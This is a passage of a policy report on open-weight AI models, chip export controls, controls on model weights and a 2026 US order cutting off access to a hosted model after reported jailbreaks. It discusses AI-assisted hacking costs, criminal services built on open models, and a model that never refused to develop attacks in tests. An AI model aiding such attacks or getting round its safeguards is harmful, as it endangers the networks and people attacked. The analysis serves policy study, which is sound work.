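Later measurements differ. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking lag at six to seven months in October 2026, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in general ability. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gets shorter lags by comparing scores on one fixed version of a public index. He finds that open models are mostly two to six months behind on the day of release, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

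| Evaluator | Open models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter standard) |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| Raschka, reported by HeadTopics | Major releases, May 2024 to December 2026 | General | 2 to 6 months |
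| AISI | Releases from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the disagreement is about when to measure the lag. Raschka found that the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 when Kimi was released. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Measuring only on release days therefore gives shorter lags than averaging over every day, as Epoch does.

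A lag in months also doesn't measure how much better the best closed models are. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). If closed models suddenly improve, an open model can be only a few months behind and still lack the ability that worries people.

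The lag could also change. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if its developers couldn't follow American developers through distillation and other means. China's lag is close to the open-weight lag only while its best developers keep publishing their weights, and Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its latest flagship model.

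### The price of an attempt

AISI also compared the cost of running an attack. An attempt on a simulated network that used 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real computing costs may differ.

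These prices are also per attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier of hacking even when it was new. AISI's comparison on short tasks is fairer, because both models in each pair solved them every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

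For harder attacks, reliability can matter more than price. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts needs ten attempts per success on average, while one that succeeds seven times in ten needs about 1.4. The weaker model is cheaper only if each attempt costs less than a seventh as much. Its failures also give the victim more chances to notice the attack.

Almost any criminal can afford $85, so the savings matter mainly to someone who wants to attack many targets. Trying 10,000 networks would cost $850,000 at the Opus price and $11,900 at the V4-Pro price.

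Falling prices also let more people afford expensive attacks. Suppose an attack takes $10,000 of computing today, and the price of that level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. The same attack would cost $1,000 to $2,000 after one year and $100 to $400 after two. A teenager might then be able to afford an attack that only an organised gang would pay for today, but would still have to find a victim and collect the money.

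Some useful attacks are already fairly cheap and don't require the best model. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, which is behind the frontier, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so an attacker could study a fix to find the flaw while users were still vulnerable to it.

### More actors, and a frontier that keeps moving

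In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model to a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each actor can train a better model for the same money.

If a university has $1 million to spend on training and a company has $1 billion, only the company can afford a capability that costs $10 million. If costs then fall tenfold, the university can afford it too. But the company's $1 billion now buys a model that would previously have cost $10 billion, and perhaps nobody else has seen what such a model can do. The company still has a thousand times the university's budget, so it will usually reach the next capability first too.

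Together the two effects produce the adaptation buffer, which Pilz and colleagues, like Toner, want governments to use. But the company's lead doesn't make the older capability less dangerous. A pathogen designed with last year's model can kill just as many people after a better model comes out, unless someone uses that model to build a defence.

Open weights speed up the access effect, because the university then needs only enough computing to run the model.

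### Downloading Kimi K3 and running it

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Forkast (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes. A hard disk can store that, but running the model at a useful speed requires keeping the weights in much faster memory. Just holding them would take 44 high-end consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each.

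Moonshot recommends a minimum of 64 AI chips. If each rents for $3 an hour, together they cost $192 an hour, or about $4,600 a day. A criminal gang could pay that for a few days, but it would also need someone who can set up the machines and a data centre willing to rent them. The chips can serve many users at once, so a gang using them alone would pay for a lot of capacity it doesn't need.

Buying access from a company that hosts K3 is much cheaper, because the company spreads the cost over its customers. The host could monitor them and cut them off, but it may not. K3's own safeguards did little in the institutes' tests, where the model never refused to develop an attack.

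People can also make large models smaller by storing each weight with fewer digits. CAISI ran a version of GLM-5.2 with weights half the original size and reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported on two tests, though it still used powerful data-centre chips. Developers can also distil a large model into a much smaller one, but this usually sacrifices more ability.

Small models improve quickly, however. Epoch found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. If that continues, a capability that appears in a closed model in April might reach open models on rented servers in the autumn and home computers by the following April. A sophisticated attacker could use it once it reached rented servers, while many opportunistic attackers would have to find a careless host or wait until it ran on home computers. The estimate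 for home computers is based on general tests, though, and a small model that does well on those may still fail to complete a 32-step attack.

### Armies and criminals

Armies have used open models for several years. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. They fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta could not enforce this on a downloaded copy. The researchers didn't say whether the army had put ChatBIT into service. Within days of the report, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

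In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen Chinese army tenders that mentioned DeepSeek. Tenders show what an army wants to buy, which may not be what it ends up using. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also has an annex on the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force and Z.ai, which it calls by its former name, Zhipu. But ties between a developer and its own country's army are weak evidence about the effect of open weights, because the army could get the model directly. ChatBIT is better evidence because it was built on a Meta model, which Meta would hardly have given to the Chinese army.

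Criminals have also used open models, though the early cases were not very impressive. In 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a service for writing scam emails that its seller said was built on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Two years later Cato Networks examined two newer services that were also called WormGPT. One ran on the open model Mixtral and the other on xAI's Grok, a hosted model, so criminals apparently use whichever models work, open or hosted.

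Some reports turn out to be false alarms. In August 2025 the security company ESET said it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which used an open-weight model from OpenAI to write its malicious code. Researchers at New York University had made it as an experiment. CrowdStrike's October 2026 report of attacks using DeepSeek's model is much stronger evidence of harm.

Many more cases of misuse have probably gone unreported, so the short list of known cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. When a Chinese state-backed group used Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025, Anthropic could describe the attacks because they went through its computers. A model running on an attacker's own machine leaves no such records. The House Homeland Security Committee found that even lawful American use of Chinese open models is often hard to track, and criminals have more reason than businesses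 to hide what they do.

### Timing real attackers

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) proposes a better measure than the open-weight lag: how long each kind of actor takes to get an adequate substitute. A model is adequate if it can do the job in question, so one that finds software flaws may be no substitute for one that can carry out a whole break-in. Commey also separates having the weights from being able to use them. An attacker gains effective access to a model as large as K3 only once the necessary hardware is also available.

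Suppose a closed model shows a new ability in January, an open model matches it in June, and a gang gets the open model working in September. The open-weight lag is five months, but the gang has waited eight. If it had bought a stolen account on the closed service in March, it would have waited only two. How soon the gang gets the ability depends on the quickest route available, and comparisons between open and closed models cover only one route.

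Investigators could directly measure the time between a model's release and an attacker's first use of it by recording which model the attacker used, where it ran and when the attacks began. Those facts would be enough to calculate the interval for the CrowdStrike case. The public debate currently includes many careful comparisons of test scores but very few records of when attacks with a particular model began.

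The data would also have to include groups that haven't managed to use a new model, because reports of successful attacks alone would make criminals seem to adopt models much faster than they do. Suppose researchers follow ten gangs for a year, and four of them start using a new model after three, four, five and eight months. The average for those four is five months, but the other six still haven't used it after twelve, so a typical gang takes more than a year.

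Researchers could also give volunteers with different levels of skill an open model and a fixed budget, and time how long they take to break into a practice network. A second group with only older tools would show how much of the speed comes from the new model, which is its marginal risk. The volunteers wouldn't have a criminal's contacts or motives, so researchers would still need to check the results against records of real attacks.

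## What controls on chips and computing power achieve

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but very few factories can make the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for running it. Nvidia and AMD design most of the AI chips that companies outside China use. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of these, and its most advanced machines come from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. American export law covers goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so it applies to this production. The finished chips must also be shipped to a buyer, which gives officials several chances to stop a sale. They also have some chance of finding the chips afterwards, because 100,000 of them, with their cooling, use about as much electricity as a small city.

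A government might use this power to slow a rival's training of frontier models, to limit how many copies of a model the rival can run, or to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. American controls help somewhat with the first two aims and very little with the third.

### American policy from 2022 to 2026

American controls on AI chips began on 7 October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2022 rule restricted chips that were both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed down the connections and sold the resulting chips, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers. BIS removed connection speed from the criteria in 2023, so Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20.

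BIS now measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is how many trillion operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H20's is about 2,400.

In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls. This memory supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to avoid delaying its calculations. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, BIS intended the rules to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair the country's own chip industry.

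The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, then extended licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Companies in the United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo could not buy them at all. Each of the roughly 120 countries in between had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though data centre companies that met security conditions could exceed it. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards the cap.

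Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, which took eighteen months. In *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026), a lawyer compares this to throwing out a toaster before buying another.

Meanwhile the administration relaxed the controls on China itself. In December 2025 it authorised sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue (Gupta and Reddie, *The LLM Mirage*, 2026). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is about as powerful as the H100, so it has nearly seven times the TPP of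 the H20.

In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts renting chips to Chinese companies, requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule. The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to act. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes that wording as a sign that the government was divided. Asked about exports the next day, President Trump defended selling less advanced chips as "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

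### Smuggled chips

Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes a controversy surrounding the California server maker Super Micro Computer over the alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China through intermediaries. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000, that money would buy about 67,000 chips, enough to run a thousand copies of Kimi K3. The $160 million smuggling network that Gomes cites was about a sixteenth that size.

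Prosecutions cover only the smugglers who are caught, so the total number of smuggled chips has to be estimated. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had entered China illegally in the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers keep their sales secret. Even the upper estimate is small compared with what the leading American companies own, but it would be enough to train a frontier model.

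Smugglers obtain new chips as well as old ones. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300, which far exceeds the January rule's limits, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

### Chips that stay abroad

A Chinese company does not need to smuggle a chip if it can rent one in Malaysia. As the American controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. The National Law Review article attributes much of this to data centres built to sell computing to Chinese customers, although smugglers probably took some of the chips.

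It was unclear whether this was legal. The 2023 rule prohibited exporting chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention renting. BIS had also advised companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, since nobody ships anything to the customer. It now maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to prohibit them. Data centre owners who relied on the old advice would have a fairly good argument in court.

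The November rule requires a data centre anywhere in the world to have a licence for its American chips if it provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. That equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Earlier that month, Nvidia had set a looser limit by telling data centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Under Nvidia's limit, a centre with 20,000 H200s could have rented 9,800 of them to Chinese customers.

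Two details of the rule may weaken it. First, companies can still rent chips for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products to show people. A company would need a licence to start training language models on those chips, but someone would have to notice the change. Second, the limit applies separately to each data centre, or to each group of centres that work together as one. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected centres, though it would be hard to use them all to train one model.

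Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. It is therefore too early to see how the rule affects rentals. Enforcement may become easier in Malaysia, where the trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

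Chinese companies could also have a foreign subsidiary buy the chips. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that such a sale needs a licence if the subsidiary's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, though administration officials dispute that the gap existed. The confusion probably came from the Diffusion Rule, which repeated some older requirements. After the government announced that it would not enforce the rule, companies could not be sure which of those requirements still applied.

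### Chinese chips and legal sales

Huawei makes China's best-known AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the company could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Not all of this production is Chinese, since TSMC made large numbers of the processors inside Huawei's earlier chips after another Chinese company ordered them, apparently on Huawei's behalf. The November rule is meant to prevent such orders by giving chip factories fewer ways to show that a design from a restricted country does not need a licence.

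For comparison, Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data centre revenue for the three months to 25 October 2026. Even if a quarter of that came from networking equipment and each chip sold for $50,000, it would have sold 1.6 million chips in those three months, most of them better than Huawei's.

Hardly any of that revenue seems to come from legal sales to China. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, before the US government stopped those sales for a few months. Nvidia can seek licences to sell the H200 there, but the chip has not had a comparable market. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter, made ten months after BIS relaxed the rule, assumes no revenue from Chinese data centres for its computing products. Beijing has discouraged its companies from depending on American chips, so the January rule changed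 less than either its supporters or its critics expected.

Sales to the Gulf are larger, and Washington encourages them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Authorisation does not mean the chips have been delivered, and large data centres take years to fill. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chips going to the Emirates need a licence under the November rule unless only pre-approved companies take part. The Gulf matters here mainly because a customer in Shanghai can use a chip in Abu Dhabi remotely, and the new limit on rentals applies in the Gulf too.

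### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors cannot visit every data centre in Southeast Asia each week. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server, because no signal can travel faster than light. If a chip is meant to be in Singapore, a server there sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the exchange takes two thousandths, the chip can be at most 300 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 thousandths. A smuggler can delay a signal but can't make it arrive early, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip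 is still where it should be.

A slow reply is weaker evidence, because an honest owner may have a bad connection. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet, so officials would have to treat a missing reply as suspicious and send someone to inspect. Someone with enough skill might extract the secret key from a chip in China and use it on a device in Singapore that replies in the chip's place. Chips already sold might be hard to add to the system. Even if officials learn that a chip has moved to China, they have no way to get it back, or to stop its use unless it can switch itself off.

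Buyers may not want such chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. A Chinese company that fears being tracked has another reason to buy from Huawei.

Location checks would help against smuggling but not against renting. A chip in Malaysia would pass them even if a company in Beijing rented it all day. To detect this, the data centre would have to know who its customers are, as the November rule requires, or the chip would have to reveal something about the computations it runs, which honest customers would dislike too.

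### What the shortage does to Chinese developers

Chinese developers say they don't have enough chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese publication 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model that the model had narrower knowledge of the world than its closed rivals because it had been trained with less computation. Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American companies had ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and that serving customers used up most of his own company's.

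Moonshot turned away paying customers after launching K3, which suggests that its shortage of computing power was real, since companies don't usually give up revenue to support a claim. Still, a developer in second place has some reason to blame a shortage.

How much this slows training depends on how fast chip stocks grow and methods improve. Suppose China has a tenth as many chips as the United States, both countries' stocks triple every year, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. Each country's effective computing power then grows ninefold a year, so even a tenfold shortage delays China by only about a year. Most estimates of the actual lag are shorter, perhaps because Chinese developers make up some of the difference through distillation, or because smuggling and renting have left them less short of chips than the example assumes.

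None of this shows that the controls failed. Chatham House is right that they did not stop DeepSeek from building competitive models, but DeepSeek might have built better ones with more chips. R1 is also weak evidence of failure, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits. R1 succeeded partly because those limits allowed a chip that was nearly as good as the banned one.

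Controls on chips do more to limit how many copies of a model a country can run than how capable its models are. If the United States has ten times as many chips as a rival, it can run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model. Better methods help a rival with fewer chips reach last year's level of ability, but they don't close this gap, because the United States can use them too. The number of copies matters to an army that wants to analyse every satellite image or an intelligence agency that wants to attack thousands of networks at once. BIS evidently agrees, since it justifies the November rule by citing the danger of restricted countries running advanced models as well as training them.

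### What the controls do about criminals

A criminal gang needs to run one copy of a model that someone else has trained. Each copy of Kimi K3 takes 64 chips, so the 750 chips that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence would run eleven copies. The Diffusion Rule, the most sweeping chip control any government has adopted, would have let a single buyer run 26 copies under its allowance for small orders.

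The November rule is also based on where a customer has its headquarters and who owns it. A gang with a shell company in Cyprus would satisfy it, whatever the gang did with the chips. Many attackers would instead buy access to the model from a company that hosts it.

BIS could lower the limit or require every data centre to check what its customers are doing. A limit low enough to stop a gang from renting 64 chips would also affect universities, hospitals and startups worldwide.

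Chip controls do affect criminals indirectly. If the controls delay a Chinese developer that would have published its model, everyone who planned to download it, including criminals, has to wait. But a chip shortage may also encourage publication. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by letting other companies host its model, and publishing may improve its reputation. Any delay to criminals is a by-product of the controls, and it ends if a developer with plenty of chips publishes a similar model.

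### Is computing power a good measure of danger?

Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, think Washington made a more basic mistake by treating computing power as a measure of how dangerous AI is. They call this the "LLM Mirage", after large language models, and argue that the controls cover the most expensive systems but leave useful weapons uncontrolled.

Their best example is from Ukraine, whose army uses small models with only millions of weights, about a thousandth as many as the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. They also describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Such a model can help destroy a ship, and no plausible limit on training computation would affect it.

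Gupta and Reddie also blame the mirage for the government's changes of course. Because officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, nobody had to show that H200 sales would not cause it. The debate was about revenue and competitiveness instead.

This argument is persuasive about targeting systems, but it matters less for the two dangers that dominate the debate over open weights. The models that can find unknown flaws in software or help a novice with virology have so far been large and general, and developing them took a great deal of computing power. Computing power is therefore a fairly useful sign of which new models to test first, even though it is a poor measure of danger in general. Gupta and Reddie write that they "do not claim that compute is irrelevant".

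Defenders of the controls can also reply that using AI on a large scale takes many chips, even if running one copy of a model takes few. If 64 chips can run 100 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own), an attacker who wants 100,000 agents at once needs 64,000 chips, which are hard to hide. This reply works better for harms that require many agents at the same time, such as an attack on every hospital in a country on the same morning. A patient thief could instead use 1,000 agents for 100 days. Someone designing a pathogen needs only one good design, because the pathogen reproduces on its own.

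Gupta and Reddie would replace fixed thresholds with continuous testing. Companies would give evaluators access to new chips before getting an export licence, researchers would try to build dangerous systems with the chips, and the Commerce Department would adjust its thresholds based on the results. If a group of mid-range chips proved enough to find software flaws automatically, the department would have to update its thresholds at once.

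That would make the limits more accurate, but not necessarily easier to enforce. BIS can control H200s because few companies buy them by the thousand. If the tests showed that an ordinary gaming computer was enough for a dangerous task, an accurate threshold would cover hundreds of millions of computers.

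## What controls on models and their weights achieve

Chip controls do little to stop a criminal who needs to run only one copy of a model, so governments have also tried to control models directly. They can restrict who receives a model's weights, who uses it through hosted access, and who copies it by distillation. The US government has applied export law to weights and hosted access, and has mostly left companies to deal with distillation.

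### A licence to send weights but not to publish them

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for capping chip sales, also created the first American export control on model weights, listed as 4E091. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the control covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Training of that size takes about a month on 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally refuse a licence to export such weights, but companies could send them to most users in 18 close allies without one.

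The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the control partly on the grounds that advanced models could help people without expertise make biological or chemical weapons. Open weights pose the same danger, but they needed no licence. The White House promised in a fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the rule would not "in any way inhibit" their publication.

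The exemption follows the published exclusion, a principle much older than AI. American export law does not control technology or software that anyone can obtain, for example from a public website, and freely pass on. Controlling information that anyone can already get would be futile and would hinder research and public debate.

The Diffusion Rule also covered closed models that foreign companies trained on American chips. A company in Malaysia that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to one customer in India, but not to post them on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

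US export law excludes published model weights, so its controls end when the developer chooses to release them. Nobody can recall published weights, but the exclusion also gives up the chance to require a licence before publication, when the government still has some leverage. The Bureau of Industry and Security has narrowed the exclusion before, and since 2020 it has kept control of certain computer files for making guns even when someone posts them online.

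A similar exception for dangerous models would probably end up in court. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the exclusion as an expression of First Amendment values. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Even if courts allowed such an exception, export law is a poor fit for the danger from terrorists, partly because an American who downloads and uses a model within the United States has not exported it. Just Security warns that controls on open models would do little about misuse at home and would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are.

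The Diffusion Rule also required no licence for closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model, so a Chinese company could have loosened an American control by publishing the weights of a more powerful one. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that open-weight models lagged leading models by about four months on average, so the control on a typical leading model would have lasted about that long if officials had measured power by general ability. It would have lasted longer if they had measured power by training computation, because Chinese developers have less computing power.

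Nobody can say how well 4E091 would have worked, because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. In May 2026, Congress's auditors at GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026), but they could not make BIS enforce it.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

The Trump administration was not enforcing the control on weights when it suddenly used export law against hosted access. In early June 2026, Amodei published an essay asking for the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. Anthropic then released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes it as essentially the company's Mythos model with added safeguards.

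According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told someone in the administration on Thursday about "jailbreaks", ways of getting around Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any foreign person to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter gave the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer.

BIS can send such an "is informed" letter privately to a single company, telling it that it now needs a licence for something. It had stopped Nvidia's H20 sales the same way in April 2025, and the only public record of that letter was Nvidia's report to investors. The June letter covered everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident, including people inside the United States. Anthropic could not tell these people apart from its other users in time, so it switched off both models for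 everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* notes that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said it was narrow, concerning certain cybersecurity tasks such as finding software flaws, and complained that it had received no detailed written evidence. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

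Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that the government had given no official explanation almost a week after the letter. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked for the order's legal basis, the technical evaluations and the criteria for restoring access. Without an official explanation, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the order was proportionate.

The government eased the controls in steps. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", and on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, Fable returned with additional safeguards. ModernAction's *US Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* describes the controls on both models as lifted, but National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions later in July.

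### Whether using a model exports it

Export controls usually apply to something that moves from one country to another. With Mythos, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out, the weights never leave American territory, and only access to the model's abilities crosses the border. Commerce counted both sending the model abroad and "releasing" it to a foreigner in the United States as exports. Lawyers call the second a deemed export. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled blueprints to a French colleague at the next desk, the law can treat this as sending them to France.

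Harvard Law Review doubts that someone who uses Fable has received the model in this sense, because users see its answers but never its weights, design or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

Commerce could reply that someone with enough of a model's answers can copy part of the model by distillation. But ordinary software raises a similar problem. Companies sell programs in a form that only machines can easily read, and the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner such a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the original code.

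The legal authority Commerce cited was also narrower than the order. One provision concerns military intelligence in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order cut off Canadians and Danes too. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology, which fits the subject better but still applies to exports.

Another theory is that individual answers can be exports, even if access to the model isn't. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law restricts instructions for a missile guidance system whether they come from an engineer or an AI model. The exclusion for published information may not cover an answer, because a reply to one user isn't a publication and the model may have combined public facts into something nobody had published.

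The Law Reform Institute put plain questions to models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that would probably need a licence in at least one category of weapons. The institute did not build anything to check the answers, so the test doesn't show that the answers would have helped an enemy.

If this theory is correct, Anthropic and its competitors may already be breaking export law by accident, since a company can be liable even when a user tricks its model. But the theory supports restricting particular answers better than it supports banning the whole model, including for harmless uses such as planning a holiday. Complying would also require companies to check each user's nationality and each answer's legal status before replying, which they can't do.

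The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. If the controls are gone, the court may have little left to decide. Congress could settle part of the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law.

### Nineteen days without Fable

The directive showed that the US government can cut off worldwide access to a hosted model in one evening. This worked because Anthropic controlled every copy it offered and obeyed the order.

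The shutdown's effect on security is less clear. If the jailbreak was as bad as officials thought, Anthropic gained 19 days to add safeguards, and attackers who relied on Fable lost access for that time. But if Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, it would have kept serving American users, including any criminals, for whom the jailbreak would have worked just as well. The order may have protected people better because the company couldn't carry it out as written. The government has not published evidence of an attack that the shutdown prevented.

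The day after the shutdown, Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, call this "the market's reply". They also report that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model a day later, and that the Japanese developer Sakana promoted a model as having no export control risk. They say none of this was a coincidence, but they offer no evidence about when Z.ai, Rio or Sakana made these decisions.

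Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so at most it brought the release forward or rewrote the advertising. The model also wasn't a full substitute for Fable. It scored below Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was still selling, on the public coding test that CAISI used. Its appeal to foreign customers was that no government could switch off a downloaded copy.

The interruption harmed lawful users. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron told Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that the ability to cut off access in this way would damage the American companies as well as their customers.

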